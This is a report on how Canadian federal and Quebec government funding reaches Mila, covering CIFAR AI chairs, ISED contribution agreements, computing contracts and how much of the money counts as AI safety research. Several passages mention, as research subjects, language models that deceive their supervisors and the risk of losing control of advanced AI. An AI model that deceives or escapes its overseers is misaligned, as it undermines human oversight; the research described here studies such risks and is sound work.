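# Who pays for Mila: federal and Quebec government funding and what it provides for AI safety research

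## Mila, its funders and how public money reaches it

Mila, the Quebec Artificial Intelligence Institute, is a non-profit research organisation in Montreal. It specialises in machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by people. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at Université de Montréal and Turing Award winner, started it as a laboratory in 1993. It now has more than 1,200 researchers and is one of Canada's three national AI institutes, along with the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton. The governments of Canada and Quebec provide most of its public money.

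Some researchers at Mila work on AI safety, and Mila incubated LawZero, a non-profit for safe-by-design AI that Bengio founded in 2025. How much public money supports such work depends on which body pays, what the contract requires, and how broadly one defines safety research. All amounts are in Canadian dollars unless otherwise noted.

### A non-profit whose professors work for universities

For most of its history, Mila was a university laboratory with no separate legal status. According to Mila, it broadened its activities in 2017 through a collaboration between Université de Montréal and McGill University, became a non-profit in 2018 and opened its present building in the Mile-Ex district in 2019. As a non-profit, it can sign contracts with governments, hire staff and take fees from companies in its own name.

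Mila's professors remained university employees. Mila says there are over 140 of them, most at Université de Montréal, McGill, Polytechnique Montréal and HEC Montréal, with others at Laval, Sherbrooke, Concordia and the École de technologie supérieure. *Un pôle mondial d’intelligence artificielle au Québec* (2021), Mila's brief to the Quebec government, describes the institute as a single home for research teams from several universities. Mila provides these researchers with shared resources: a building, computing clusters, software engineers, administrative staff, a team that builds applied AI for companies, and help for start-ups.

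The cost of research "at Mila" is spread across several organizations' accounts. For example, a university pays the salary of a professor who studies deception in language models. A federal research grant, which the university administers, might pay two of her doctoral students, and a research chair might pay a third. Mila provides the desks and perhaps the computers for the experiments, and only these appear in Mila's own spending. Mila's budget therefore understates what the public spends on research by its members. The budget also covers a good deal besides research, such as training courses for businesses, so counting all of it as research spending would overstate what Mila spends on research.

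### Who pays, and by which route

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal department in charge of AI policy, provides most of the federal money that reaches Mila. Much of it passes first through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a Toronto non-profit that is funded mainly by the federal government and has backed AI research since 1983. Quebec's funding comes from its ministry of the economy, innovation and energy.

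The longest funding route runs from ISED through CIFAR to Montreal. ISED gives CIFAR ten years of funding for research and talent. CIFAR uses part of it to maintain research and training centres at the three institutes, and part for the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, which are renewable five-year awards to individual professors. In *Canada’s AI research program names final batch of professors*, an article for the business news site The Logic, Hemmadi (2026) reported that the chairs help both institutes and universities pay for faculty and their laboratories. Some of the money CIFAR spends on Mila professors may therefore not pass through Mila's accounts.

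ISED also pays Mila directly, rather than through CIFAR, under contracts for services to business and for a computing cluster. Quebec pays Mila directly too. In 2026 the ministry granted it $36 million, which BetaKit's *Québec government invests $36 million to sustain Mila’s AI research* attributed to the province's five-year innovation strategy. Provincial support is as old as federal support. Hemmadi (2022), in *Canada bet big on a national AI strategy*, noted that all three institutions had received significant sums from their provinces.

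A fourth route bypasses Mila. Canada has three federal research councils, which cover natural sciences and engineering, health, and the social sciences and humanities. They fund AI research through grants that professors apply for and universities hold. These grants don't appear in any list of what governments pay Mila, even when the professor does the work in Mila's building and the paper carries Mila's name.

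In a July 2025 registration, Mila reported about $21.2 million in government funding, according to the Investigative Journalism Foundation's *Mila* data page: $7.9 million from CIFAR, $7.2 million from Quebec's economy ministry, $5.9 million from ISED, and less than $250,000 combined from the National Research Council and the City of Montreal. The research councils are not listed, for the reason just given. CIFAR is listed, but the money it passes on is largely federal, so a total that includes both ISED's payments to CIFAR and CIFAR's payments to Mila counts the same dollars twice.

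### What a contribution agreement is

ISED pays CIFAR and Mila under contribution agreements. ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025) defines the term loosely, as a legal document that sets out a transfer of funds and its conditions. In practice, the government promises to pay an organisation for stated activities, up to a ceiling and until an end date. The organisation submits claims and reports on results. It does not have to repay the money, but it may spend it only on the stated activities.

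Mila signed its own agreement with ISED in February 2022. ISED's *Grants and Contributions*, the public register of such contracts, lists a ceiling of $20 million, an end date of March 31, 2026, and the purpose of increasing the capacity of businesses, non-profits, hospitals and public agencies to develop, adopt, use or commercialise AI. The parties can amend any of these terms. By March 2025, according to the register, they had raised the ceiling to $28 million and moved the end date to March 2027, but had not changed the purpose.

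Other conditions cover the institutes' spending and revenue. ISED allots each institute at most 15% for operations and maintenance, and found that Mila had used 12%. It also sets a target for each institute to get half its revenue from non-federal sources, meaning provinces, industry partners and fees for services. Mila stood at 53%, a little above Vector and Amii. The target matters indirectly for safety research because it gives an institute a continuing reason to seek money from companies and the province, whatever its scientists would prefer to study.

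Public funding can be reported in at least three ways: the amount a minister or budget promises, the maximum set in a signed agreement, and the amount the recipient has received. These figures can differ by a factor of twenty. In April 2024 the federal government announced $50 million for AI safety (CIFAR, *Federal government announces support for AI priorities*, 2024). That November, ISED signed an agreement with CIFAR for the research portion, which ISED's *Grants and Contributions* lists at $27 million until March 2029. CIFAR awarded $2.4 million from the programme during 2025, according to *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026). That total covers awards to researchers across the country, so it is not the amount Mila received.

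Contracted money is not always paid on schedule. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada, a non-profit that runs computing for academic research, had a federal agreement to spend about $619,000 on AI computing in 2022–23 but spent nothing. The following year it spent $1.2 million of $2.3 million. ISED attributed this to project delays, mainly in procurement, and reported that CIFAR had also deferred money from one year to the next, but that the institutes had kept to their agreed spending profiles. A contract's ceiling is therefore a fair guide to how much Mila will eventually get from ISED, but a worse guide to when researchers elsewhere in the system will receive their money.

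### The federal strategy from 2017 to 2026

Nearly all the federal money described so far comes from one programme, the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy. It arose from a fear that Canada was losing AI researchers. Google had bought the start-up of Geoffrey Hinton, the University of Toronto's best-known AI researcher, in 2013, and other American firms were hiring professors and students away from Canadian universities. University administrators and business executives lobbied Ottawa for help. The March 2017 budget gave CIFAR $125 million over five years to recruit and keep researchers, which CIFAR used to create the chairs and establish the three institutes (CIFAR, 2022).

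The federal strategy was never the only public support for AI in Montreal, and at the start it was not the largest. Mila's 2021 brief lists $44 million for Quebec under the strategy, along with $93 million from a federal research excellence fund in 2016 and $100 million from the province for an AI cluster in 2017. These sums went to Quebec's AI sector as a whole, not only to Mila.

The 2021 budget provided $443.8 million for the second phase, covering 2021 to 2031. The split below combines ISED's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* with the breakdown that Mila (2022) published at the launch. Canadian fiscal years run from April to March.

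| Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Fiscal years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR | $208 million | Chairs, research and training at the institutes, CIFAR's own programmes | 2021–22 to 2030–31 |
| Global Innovation Clusters (industry consortia) | $125 million | Commercial AI projects | 2021–22 to 2025–26 |
| Mila, Vector and Amii | $60 million, up to $20 million each | Helping businesses and other organisations use AI | 2021–22 to 2025–26 |
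| Digital Research Alliance of Canada | $40 million | Computing for AI researchers | 2022–23 to 2026–27 |
| Standards Council of Canada | $8.6 million | AI standards | 2021–22 to 2025–26 |

The lines add up to $441.6 million, $2.2 million short of the total. The difference is probably in CIFAR's share. Mila's release lists $160 million for talent and $48 million for CIFAR's other programmes, while Hemmadi reported $162.2 million for talent.

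More importantly, the purpose of the funding changed. In the first phase, all of it went to CIFAR for people and research. In the second, CIFAR's share fell to 47%, and $185 million, split between the clusters and the institutes, was for commercialisation. The money that ISED began to pay Mila directly was new to the institute, and it was for commercialisation rather than research. CIFAR received ten years of funding, while the institutes received five.

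The federal government has since extended some of the five-year funding. Its 2024 Fall Economic Statement, a mid-year budget update, added $174 million to the strategy, including $24 million over three years for the institutes' work with business.

In June 2026 the government replaced the strategy with a larger one called AI for All. Swensrude (2026), in *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy*, put its total at $2.3 billion. This total isn't directly comparable with the $125 million of 2017, though it is about eighteen times as large, because the two figures measure different things. The plan itself, ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, devotes $700 million to affordable computing for small and medium-sized companies, $500 million to a fund that can buy shares in Canadian technology firms, and $500 million to regional programmes for AI adoption and commercialisation.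 Together these make up $1.7 billion, close to three-quarters of the reported total. Another $200 million is for a health programme, and two lines of $100 million each are for health data.

Two items in the plan name the three institutes. The government will spend $130 million on commercialisation programmes across them, including support for researchers who want to found companies, and will expand the chairs programme from 130 researchers to nearly 200. The plan gives no dollar figure for the new chairs. It also sets aside $50 million, about 2% of its total, for the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI), a federal body launched in November 2024. These sums have only been announced, and how much Mila receives will depend on later agreements.

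### What counts as safety money

Governments use the word "safety" broadly. ISED's evaluation of the second phase defines AI safety as practices and principles that ensure AI is designed and used in ways that benefit humanity and minimise potential harm, which covers almost any well-meant project. The opening chapter of AI for All, on protecting Canadians, includes sexual deepfakes, election misinformation, biased algorithms, consumer privacy and children's conversations with chatbots. It also covers evaluations of AI models and work with leading AI companies on the threats advanced systems pose to cybersecurity and national security.

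These are different research problems, and someone worried about one may care little about another. Two terms help distinguish them. *Advanced-AI safety* is research on preventing loss of control, dangerous misuse or deception by highly capable AI systems. *Broad AI safety* includes that research as well as work on misinformation, bias, privacy, chatbot harms and the reliability of everyday systems. Mila houses both kinds. Reihaneh Rabbany, a professor there, and her colleagues have built an open-source fact-checking assistant for journalists, which AI for All presents as an example of the institutes' practical value. The assistant counts only as broad AI safety, while LawZero's attempt to build AI that can oversee other, more autonomous AI systems also counts as advanced-AI safety.

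All the funding from CIFAR's research programme for CAISI supports broad AI safety, but only by looking at each project can one tell whether it also supports advanced-AI safety. CIFAR says the programme covers short- and long-term risks of frontier systems, the most capable AI models of the day, as well as social effects. However, Lowey (2025) reported in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* that when the programme began, its directors planned to start with known and emerging risks and leave aside the possibility that AI far more intelligent than people could threaten human survival.

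*Earmarked* safety money is public money whose contract or announcement reserves it for AI safety. The $27 million agreement between ISED and CIFAR qualifies because its stated purpose is research on AI safety and AI risks. A Canada CIFAR AI Chair does not, even when the professor who holds it works only on safety, because the professor chose that subject and the funder did not require it. The chairs are designed to be flexible. ISED's evaluation gives AI safety as an example of a subject that chairholders could take up quickly because their funding was stable and had few conditions, but they are also free to move on to other subjects.

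Mila's direct agreement with ISED is harder to classify. One of the three aims of the programme behind it is to encourage the responsible development and use of AI, with mention of human rights and inclusion. On a generous reading, some of the $28 million could therefore count as funding for broad AI safety. But the results ISED expects from Mila are engagements with partner organisations, new innovations, skills for those organisations' employees, and economic and social benefits. None of these requires Mila to do safety research, so the agreement adds nothing to the earmarked total.

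## The Canada CIFAR AI Chairs

ISED's contract with Mila pays for services to businesses, not for professors' research on AI safety. Mila professors who want federal money for that research can get it through a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, which comes on top of their university salary and lets them choose their subject.

### From nomination to renewal

Mila, Vector or Amii nominates a researcher for a chair, and international reviewers then assess the nomination, according to CIFAR's *Canada's top international AI talent grows to 80* (2019). CIFAR announced the first 29 chairs in 2018, after review by a committee of senior scientists from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Facebook and universities such as Stanford and Princeton. In 2019, CIFAR named two new chairs at Mila, with Facebook as a partner, and stated that both would have total independence in their research.

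The first awards covered direct research costs, such as equipment and graduate students' pay, and a personal stipend for the professor, according to Research Money's *CIFAR unveils first cohort of AI chairs*. Chairholders mostly talk about hiring. In CIFAR's *Strengthening Canada's AI talent ecosystem* (2025), one described hiring more postdoctoral researchers and giving students more time for research. Graduate students often earn part of their living as teaching assistants, and those paid with chair money can spend that time on research instead.

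CIFAR's *Advancing AI research in Canada* (2025) includes comments from three Mila professors about the award. Aishwarya Agrawal said it let her pursue research that needed long-term funding. Siamak Ravanbakhsh said it let his group take risks and explore, and David Rolnick said it had supported students in areas that are harder to fund. CIFAR collected these comments for its own website and was unlikely to print complaints. Still, all three describe work that an ordinary project grant, with its fixed plan, would not easily cover. A professor starting on an unfamiliar safety problem would need the same freedom.

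CIFAR can renew a chair for another five years. In April 2023, CIFAR and the Vector Institute renewed seven chairs, the first renewals under the second phase of the strategy (Hemmadi, 2023, *CIFAR names 8 new research chairs under renewed Pan-Canadian AI Strategy*). On its programme page, CIFAR describes the award as long-term, dedicated research funding, but gives no criteria for renewal and mentions no matching payment from the university. Its announcements name the professors whose chairs it has renewed but not any it has turned down, so outsiders can't tell how often it refuses a renewal.

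### What one chair is worth

CIFAR announces totals for groups of chairs, not the value of each award, so that value has to be estimated from averages. The simplest estimate uses the $208 million that the 2021 budget gave CIFAR over ten years, which is $20.8 million a year, or about $160,000 a year for each of some 130 chairs.

That figure overestimates the typical award because $48 million of the total is for CIFAR's core activities. These include research programmes in fields far from AI, according to ISED's (2022) evaluation of its funding to CIFAR. Without the core activities, the average falls to about $123,000, which still includes money for training programmes and the institutes' research centres. In the strategy's first phase, chairs had a budget of $86.5 million out of $125 million, according to The Logic's *CIFAR expands AI research chairs, announces new research programs*. If chairs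 received the same share of the second-phase money, the average would be about $85,000.

The awards CIFAR announced in May 2026 are a better guide because both the total amount and the recipients' names are known. CIFAR put $24 million towards 42 chairs for five years, an average of about $114,000 per chair per year.

| Basis | Money per year | Chairs | Average per chair per year |
|---|---|---|---|
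| First chairs, 2018 (if over five years) | $6 million | 29 | $207,000 |
| All second-phase money to CIFAR | $20.8 million | 130 | $160,000 |
| Second-phase money without CIFAR's core activities | $16 million | 130 | $123,000 |
| Awards of May 2026 | $4.8 million | 42 | $114,000 |

If the first and last rows are comparable, the average award has fallen by almost half since 2018, before adjusting for inflation. This would make sense, because the number of chairs has grown about fivefold on a flat budget. ISED put the strategy's annual budget at CIFAR at about $16 million in the first phase, and the second phase works out to the same amount.

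The ten-year averages assume, probably wrongly, that second-phase money pays for 130 chairs every year from 2021 to 2031. By March 2021 CIFAR had recorded only $66.1 million of the first phase's $125 million as revenue, so first-phase money was probably still paying for some chairs after the second phase began. CIFAR has also now committed all its second-phase talent money, although some terms end well before 2031. Individual chairs could therefore have received more than $160,000 in some years, but the May 2026 awards suggest that most new chairs are worth considerably less.

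Some institutes combine chairs with other support. Amii is giving the University of Alberta $30 million over five years for 20 AI research chairs, whose holders can then become Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, according to Academica's *UAlberta receives $30M investment from Amii to support 20 AI research chairs*. The money comes from the national strategy through CIFAR and averages $300,000 a year per professor. This is far above the other averages, so it presumably covers part of the cost of hiring the professors as well as their research.

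### The chairs at Mila

CIFAR's directory and renewal announcements together list at least 43 chairs at Mila, about 30% of the national total. *Leading in a New Era*, Mila's impact report for 2024–25, gives a total of 197 faculty members, so roughly one in five holds a chair. That year, CIFAR renewed 14 Mila chairs and appointed a new one.

At the May 2026 average, 43 chairs would cost about $4.9 million a year. Much of that money probably goes through Mila's accounts. ISED found in 2022 that 93% of the strategy money CIFAR administered had gone directly to the three institutes, while CIFAR had kept the rest for administration, coordination and a programme on AI and society. If this still holds, chairs could account for more than half of the $7.9 million that Mila reported receiving from CIFAR in 2025.

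### What ISED's evaluation found

The fullest public evidence on whether the chairs programme works comes from an evaluation of the strategy's second phase by ISED's own audit and evaluation branch. The evaluators reviewed documents, research literature and programme data, ran or used five surveys, wrote four case studies and held 38 interviews. Fifteen interviews were with chairholders or members of the programme's international advisory committee, and 14 were with executives and board members of the organisations that receive the money. Of the 120 chairs surveyed, 72 replied.

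ISED's evaluation covers the period up to March 31, 2025, and includes training figures for the full fiscal year that ended that day. ISED must therefore have completed it in the spring of 2025 or later, although the title page is dated January 2025. The figures for the number of chairs stop at 2023–24.

The number of Canada CIFAR AI Chairs was growing on schedule, from 113 in 2021–22 to 121 the next year and 129 in 2023–24, against a target of 135 by March 2026. In 2023–24, 310 of the chairs' graduate students completed their studies, almost double the target of 160.

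In the survey, 40% of the chairs said they had considered a similar position at an institution abroad, and another 21% had considered positions both abroad and elsewhere in Canada. ISED cites this combined 61% as evidence that the programme attracts and retains researchers. Forty-two percent said their research would not have happened without CIFAR's money, and about half said its scope, quality or timing would have suffered. When ISED asked what was most useful about the programme, 85% chose the flexibility to recruit researchers and students.

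These answers suggest that chair holders value their chairs and use them mainly to hire. They are much weaker evidence about what would happen without the programme. The 61% represents about 44 people who had considered going abroad, but considering a move doesn't mean having an offer or being ready to accept one. The survey also went only to chair holders, so it would have missed any researcher who turned down a chair for a job in California, or who gave one up and left.

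Recipients also have a reason to say that their funding matters, especially to the department that provides it. ISED warned in its 2022 evaluation that interviewees who benefited from the money might give overly positive answers. The later evaluation lists only two limitations: many projects were at an early stage, and other federal programmes made it hard to isolate the strategy's effect. A more convincing test would compare chairholders with professors whom the institutes nominated but reviewers narrowly rejected, looking at whether they stayed in Canada and what they published over the following five years.

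ISED also reported that the Paulson Institute, an American think tank, ranked Canada second in the world in 2019 for its share of the most elite AI researchers, with 10%. By 2022 Canada had dropped to sixth, with 3%. ISED attributes the drop to faster growth in other countries' research communities. The programme did not maintain Canada's position, though Canada might have fallen further without the chairs.

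### How chair money reaches safety research

Chair funding supports safety research only when a professor chooses to work on it. The example research topics on CIFAR's programme page include drug discovery, autonomous vehicles and natural language processing, but not safety. ISED's evaluation named safety as a subject that chairs could turn to quickly, but didn't report how many had done so or at which institute.

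Bengio is the clearest example at Mila of a chair holder who turned to safety research. CIFAR noted in 2024 that he was leading the international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, and in March 2025 he announced that he would step down as Mila's scientific director to spend more time on safety research and international policy. He may be the Mila professor who least needed a chair to change subject, since he is the most-cited computer scientist in the world and could probably have found the money elsewhere. The same five years of funding could matter much more to a less famous professor.

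David Krueger, another chair at Mila and Université de Montréal, works on aligning AI systems with human intentions and on the risks of losing control of them. His research, like Bengio's, counts as work on the safety of advanced AI.

Other Mila chairs do work that fits the broad definition. Catherine Régis co-directs CIFAR's research programme for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Reihaneh Rabbany and her colleagues built OpenFake, a collection of political images for training and testing deepfake detectors. Mila reported that detectors trained on it did significantly better than those trained on existing collections. Danilo Bzdok and his colleagues studied why AI models make things up. They found that internal units that normally correspond to concepts become active even when the input is degraded or meaningless, so the model in effect detects a pattern that isn't there. According to Mila,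 identifying these units and switching them off can stop false answers from reaching the user.

If Bengio and Krueger each receive the average award of May 2026, their chairs together bring in about $230,000 a year. Adding Régis, Rabbany and Bzdok raises the total to about $570,000. These figures are rough, because other Mila chairs may do some safety work and these five may spend part of their awards on other subjects. Mila doesn't say which grants paid for OpenFake or for the study of made-up answers.

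The same freedom allows chairs to work on making AI more powerful. Among the professors CIFAR renewed at the Vector Institute in May 2026, David Duvenaud works on AI safety, while Jeff Clune recently co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a company trying to build AI that improves itself. CIFAR's directory lists company affiliations for several chairs at Mila: Google DeepMind for Agrawal and Doina Precup, Microsoft for Jackie Cheung, and the Canadian AI company Cohere for Joelle Pineau. None of this breaks the programme's rules, because its purpose is to keep talented researchers in Canada, whatever they work on.

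An institute has some influence over what its chairs research, through the people it nominates. Amii has used its nominations to recruit researchers from outside computer science who can apply AI to their own fields, and its new chairs in 2026 include a biologist and a cognitive scientist. Mila could likewise nominate more people who work on advanced-AI safety. That would direct public money towards safety research without changing the programme, although those researchers could later move to other topics.

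### The 2025–26 renewal

By 2025 the institutes were worried that the money for new chairs would soon run out. That July, Mila, Vector, Amii and CIFAR jointly asked Evan Solomon, the federal AI minister, for $434 million. The Logic obtained the proposal through an access to information request, and its contents appear in an article by Hemmadi (2026), in *AI institutes pushed Ottawa for a $434M renewal of AI strategy*. It had four main parts:

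- $186 million to extend the chairs programme to 2036
- $108 million to renew commercialisation programmes
- $75 million for a fund to invest in companies founded by scientists
- $65 million for administration and operations

These amounts add up to the full $434 million, which leaves nothing specifically for safety research. The institutes may have expected safety research to benefit from the chairs or to be funded through the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Even so, Canada's main AI research organisations did not include a separate sum for safety when they told the government what they needed most.

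They argued that the chairs were needed because of competition for researchers, pointing to the large pay packages that technology companies were offering and to professors who had left Canadian universities for Elon Musk's company xAI, ETH Zurich and MIT. They also argued that timing mattered, because academics often start looking for a new position up to a year in advance. They warned that by the end of March 2026 Canada would have no way to recruit more AI researchers. If the government had spent all of the $186 million in the five extra years, from 2031 to 2036, that would have been about $37 million a year, more than twice what the strategy gives CIFAR now.

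The government didn't include the request in its November 2025 budget. Solomon was preparing a new national strategy instead, and his office said it would consider the chairs as part of that work.

On May 21, 2026, at an AI conference in Edmonton, the federal government and CIFAR announced $24 million for 42 new and renewed chairs (Davidson, 2026, *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent*). Hemmadi reported that this was the last of the $162.2 million for talent in the 2021 budget, although some news coverage, including CTV News' *Feds pledge $24M to further increase Canadian AI research*, made it sound like new funding. Adding it to the strategy's earlier total would count it twice.

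In this batch, CIFAR renewed five Mila chairs, including that of Hugo Larochelle, Bengio's successor as scientific director, but appointed no new ones there. Amii received 32 of the 42 awards, including 20 new appointments, and Vector received the other five, including two new ones. This makes 22 new chairs and 20 renewals. BetaKit's *Canada injects millions into AI research program amid “global war” for talent* reverses the two figures, but Davidson's list of names supports 22 and 20.

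Elissa Strome, who runs the strategy at CIFAR, told Hemmadi that all current chairs had funding until at least March 2027, and that there would be no gap if the government extended the programme before then. She acknowledged that CIFAR would have been in trouble if the government had shown no interest in AI over the previous nine months.

### How many chairs there are, and how many there will be

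Two weeks later, AI for All included a promise to expand the programme from 130 chairs to nearly 200. On the day of the launch, CIFAR's *Statement on Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026) put the existing number of chairs at over 140, while University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization* gave it as 143.

The best current figure for the number of chairs the programme supports is 143, from Davidson's announcement in May, which includes the new appointments. CIFAR's "over 140" is the same number, rounded. The plan's 130 looks like an older figure, since it is close to the 129 that ISED recorded for 2023–24.

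If 143 includes all 22 people appointed in May 2026, there were only 121 chairs just before the announcement, eight fewer than two years earlier. Some chairs may have left Canada, retired or failed to win renewal, which would fit the institutes' complaint about losing people. The drop may also reflect slight differences in how CIFAR and ISED count chairs.

The size of the promised increase depends on the starting number. Going from 130 to 200 would add 70 chairs (54%), while going from 143 would add at most 57 (40%). At the May 2026 average, 200 chairs would cost about $23 million a year, compared with the $16 million a year CIFAR has been receiving under the strategy for chairs and everything else. Because CIFAR has already committed its existing talent money, the government will have to pay to renew the current chairs as well as to fund the new ones.

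The government hasn't said how much it will provide, and CIFAR's response to the plan doesn't give a sum either. Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026) describes the new strategy as a five-year programme, which would run until 2031. The institutes had asked for 2036. In Mila's *Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026), Larochelle welcomed the additional chairs and said that linking them to the Canadian AI Safety Institute and Mila's AI Safety Studio would help Canada guide AI responsibly. The government has not said that any of the new chairs must work on safety, or how many will go to Mila.

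The federal budget of November 2026 was an obvious place to provide money for the chairs, but the most prominent AI measures in *Investing In Intelligence* (2026), a summary of the budget by the law firm Gowling WLG, don't include a sum for them. Those measures concern computing capacity, support for Canadian AI companies and wider use of AI by businesses. If the government doesn't sign an agreement with CIFAR by March 2027, the first of the current chairs could reach the end of their terms with no money for renewal.

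## Federal contributions for business services, computing and university research

ISED's contract paying Mila to help businesses use AI also ends in March 2027. ISED has a second direct contract with Mila, for a computing cluster, and other federal programmes pay Mila's professors through their universities. Of these, only the university money includes a part set aside for AI safety, and that part is small.

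### What contract 514400 requires

The federal contracts register publishes only a summary of each agreement. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada first listed contract 514400 at $20 million, and by March 2025 the parties had raised it to $28 million and extended it by a year.

The extra $8 million is a third of the $24 million that the 2024 Fall Economic Statement provided for the three institutes' work with business, so the government probably divided the money equally among them. The amended contract covers six fiscal years and averages about $4.7 million a year.

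In the amended summary, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada lists five expected results:

- The institutes support projects and training, which ISED calls engagements, with businesses, health organisations and non-profits.
- These engagements create new innovations.
- The partner organisations become better able to develop, adopt, use or commercialise AI.
- Their employees learn new skills for doing so.
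- The engagements produce economic and social benefits.

All five depend on an organisation outside Mila that wants to use or sell AI. This partner could be a hospital that needs help checking a diagnostic model for errors, or a bank that wants to protect its chatbot from attackers. Both projects would count as broad AI safety. But a professor studying whether a language model will deceive the people supervising it has no obvious partner, and her findings may not lead to a product or improve anyone's skills at work. Mila would have trouble justifying the cost of her experiments under this contract.

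In March 2025, four months after the federal government launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the parties added money and time for the same work. ISED could also have added responsible AI, one of the programme's aims, to these results, but did not.

The contract may still help safety researchers a little through overhead, some of which may pay for things that everyone in the building uses. If Mila keeps spending 12% on operations and maintenance, below its 15% limit, about $3.4 million of the $28 million will go to these costs over six years.

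### What businesses got from it

ISED's evaluation of the national strategy gives results for each institute. The figures below come from the institutes' own performance data for 2024–25 and show the percentage of industry partners that reported each result.

| Result | Target | Mila | Vector | Amii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better equipped to develop, adopt, use or commercialise AI | 50–70% | 76% | 79% | 100% |
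| New or improved products, services or processes | 30–50% | 67% | 79% | 100% |
| Improved outcomes, such as higher productivity or lower costs | 30–50% | 62% | 75% | 86% |

Mila beat every target but ranked last of the three institutes on each one. It did better in training, where 96% of its participants said they had developed new skills or knowledge, the highest share of the three that year. Together the institutes recorded 907 engagements in 2024–25, twice their target for 2026, and people interviewed for the evaluation said that demand from smaller companies still exceeded the institutes' capacity.

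ISED also ran its own survey of Mila's industry partners, and 68 of 228 replied. Of these, 24 said they had developed at least one new AI product or tool after working with Mila, and 24 said they had improved existing ones, though some may have done both. Ten said working with Mila had made no noticeable difference to their knowledge or skills. No respondent from Amii or Vector said this.

This is reasonable evidence that many companies found Mila useful, but it can't show how much they would have achieved without it, because the evaluation didn't compare them with similar companies that had received no help. The institutes also collected the performance data themselves, and fewer than a third of Mila's partners answered the survey. Companies that had benefited from Mila were probably more likely to reply.

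ISED didn't measure safety as an outcome of the programme. Its closest measure was a survey question about which AI capabilities had improved. Among Mila's partners, 37 chose developing models, 24 chose collecting and processing data, 15 chose AI ethics and governance, and 10 chose commercialisation. This suggests that some of the business money supports responsible use of AI. However, the survey didn't ask what had changed, so a company that wrote a privacy policy could have given the same answer as one that tested its model for dangerous failures.

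Sixty-seven percent of partners said that collaborating with Mila researchers had significantly improved their organisation's ability to commercialise AI, while 52% said the same of workshops and other training. The business programme therefore relies on Mila's scientific strength, even though ISED doesn't pay for research through it.

### The $130 million in AI for All

The likely successor to this contract is the $130 million promised in AI for All for commercialising research at the three institutes. According to BetaKit's *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*, the funding includes support for founders-in-residence, people who build start-ups from research ideas. A researcher with an idea for a safety-testing company might qualify, but probably not one who only wants to publish safety research.

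The government hasn't announced how much Mila will receive. An equal third would be about $43 million, or about $8.7 million a year if spread over the strategy's five years, almost twice the annual average under Mila's current contract. An equal split would be consistent with the 2021 budget, which allowed each institute up to $20 million. But the government could also divide the money by results or demand, and Mila's figures in ISED's evaluation would not give it an advantage over the other two institutes.

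The $130 million is more than the $108 million the institutes requested in July 2025 to renew their commercialisation programmes. They also asked for $75 million to invest in companies founded by scientists. BetaKit reported that a new Venture Scientist Fund, run with the investment firm Inovia Capital, aims to raise US$100 million (about $125 million) and back at least 55 start-ups from the institutes. It is unclear whether any of the $130 million will go into this fund, but money invested in start-ups would not be income for Mila.

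ISED would need to sign a new agreement or extend the current one before March 31, 2027 for Mila to keep providing federally funded business services without a break. It has already extended the current agreement once. Mila may also get new work. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, told reporters at Mila in June 2026 that the institutes would help provide free AI literacy training to Canadians. None of these plans would require Mila to spend the commercialisation money on safety research.

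### The computing contract

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's (ISED) second direct contract with Mila, number 515517, is more useful to researchers. The department lists a maximum of $19,728,023 from April 1, 2025, to March 31, 2029, or about $4.9 million a year. Mila must use the money to add a computing cluster, a group of linked servers that can train and run large AI models. The contract also provides for researchers to have access to Canadian datasets, secure storage and software tools.

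The money probably comes from the $2 billion that the federal government announced for AI computing in its 2024 budget. According to ISED's evaluation, $200 million of that would go to the Digital Research Alliance of Canada and the three institutes to expand existing computing capacity in the near term. The purpose listed for Mila's contract is almost identical. If the money comes from there, Mila's share is about 10%.

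The cluster is for researchers across Canada and for industry, so Mila's own researchers will get less than its contract limit suggests. The register calls for "equitable access" for researchers but contains no rule for how Mila should divide computing time between universities and companies, and no reserved share for safety research. Mila might be able to set some time aside for safety experiments, but a large reservation would be hard to reconcile with equitable access for researchers in every field.

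TamIA, an older cluster that Mila launched with Université Laval and the computing organisation Calcul Québec, is on Laval's campus in Quebec City. At full capacity it will have 75 servers and 4,000 processor cores. Université Laval (2025) put the cost at $21.6 million, of which the federal government paid $13 million, Quebec $6.4 million and other partners $2.2 million. Mila's new contract is worth almost as much as TamIA cost, so it could plausibly pay for a cluster of similar size.

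TamIA is one of three clusters in a national network for AI research. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada gives priority access to professors who lead research groups at the AI institutes, and general access to other Canadian researchers who use AI. A Mila professor studying deceptive AI gets the same priority as a colleague designing delivery routes, because both belong to Mila. A safety researcher at a university with no link to the institutes has to use general access.

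The procurement delays that held back the Alliance's spending affected this network. Most of the work ran one to two years late, mainly because many organisations were involved and equipment was scarce. The partners also took time to agree on how to share the specialised chips. Mila holds the new contract itself, so it may have fewer organisations to consult, but it still has to buy the same kind of equipment.

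Contract 515517 is separate from a larger private project that Mila has joined, and the register doesn't link the two. In September 2025, Mila (2025) announced a research computing hub with the companies 5C and Hypertec on a campus in the LaSalle district of Montreal. The announced total of up to $250 million is investment in the campus, not a grant to Mila.

### Research money that goes through the universities

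The three federal research councils pay grants to the professors' universities, so calculating a total for Mila would require matching its members' names against the councils' awards, then deciding how much of each grant supported AI research. Few of these grants are likely to include safety in their terms, because the professor usually proposes the subject, rather than the government.

Some joint competitions name safety as a subject. IVADO's *Canada-France partnership to support research on artificial intelligence* (2025) describes $3,292,500 in funding from the three councils and IVADO for ten projects with French researchers, or about $329,000 each. The projects cover generative AI and the security and safety of embedded AI (software built into devices such as vehicles or medical equipment). This research concerns the reliability of everyday systems, so most of it would count as AI safety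 in the broad sense.

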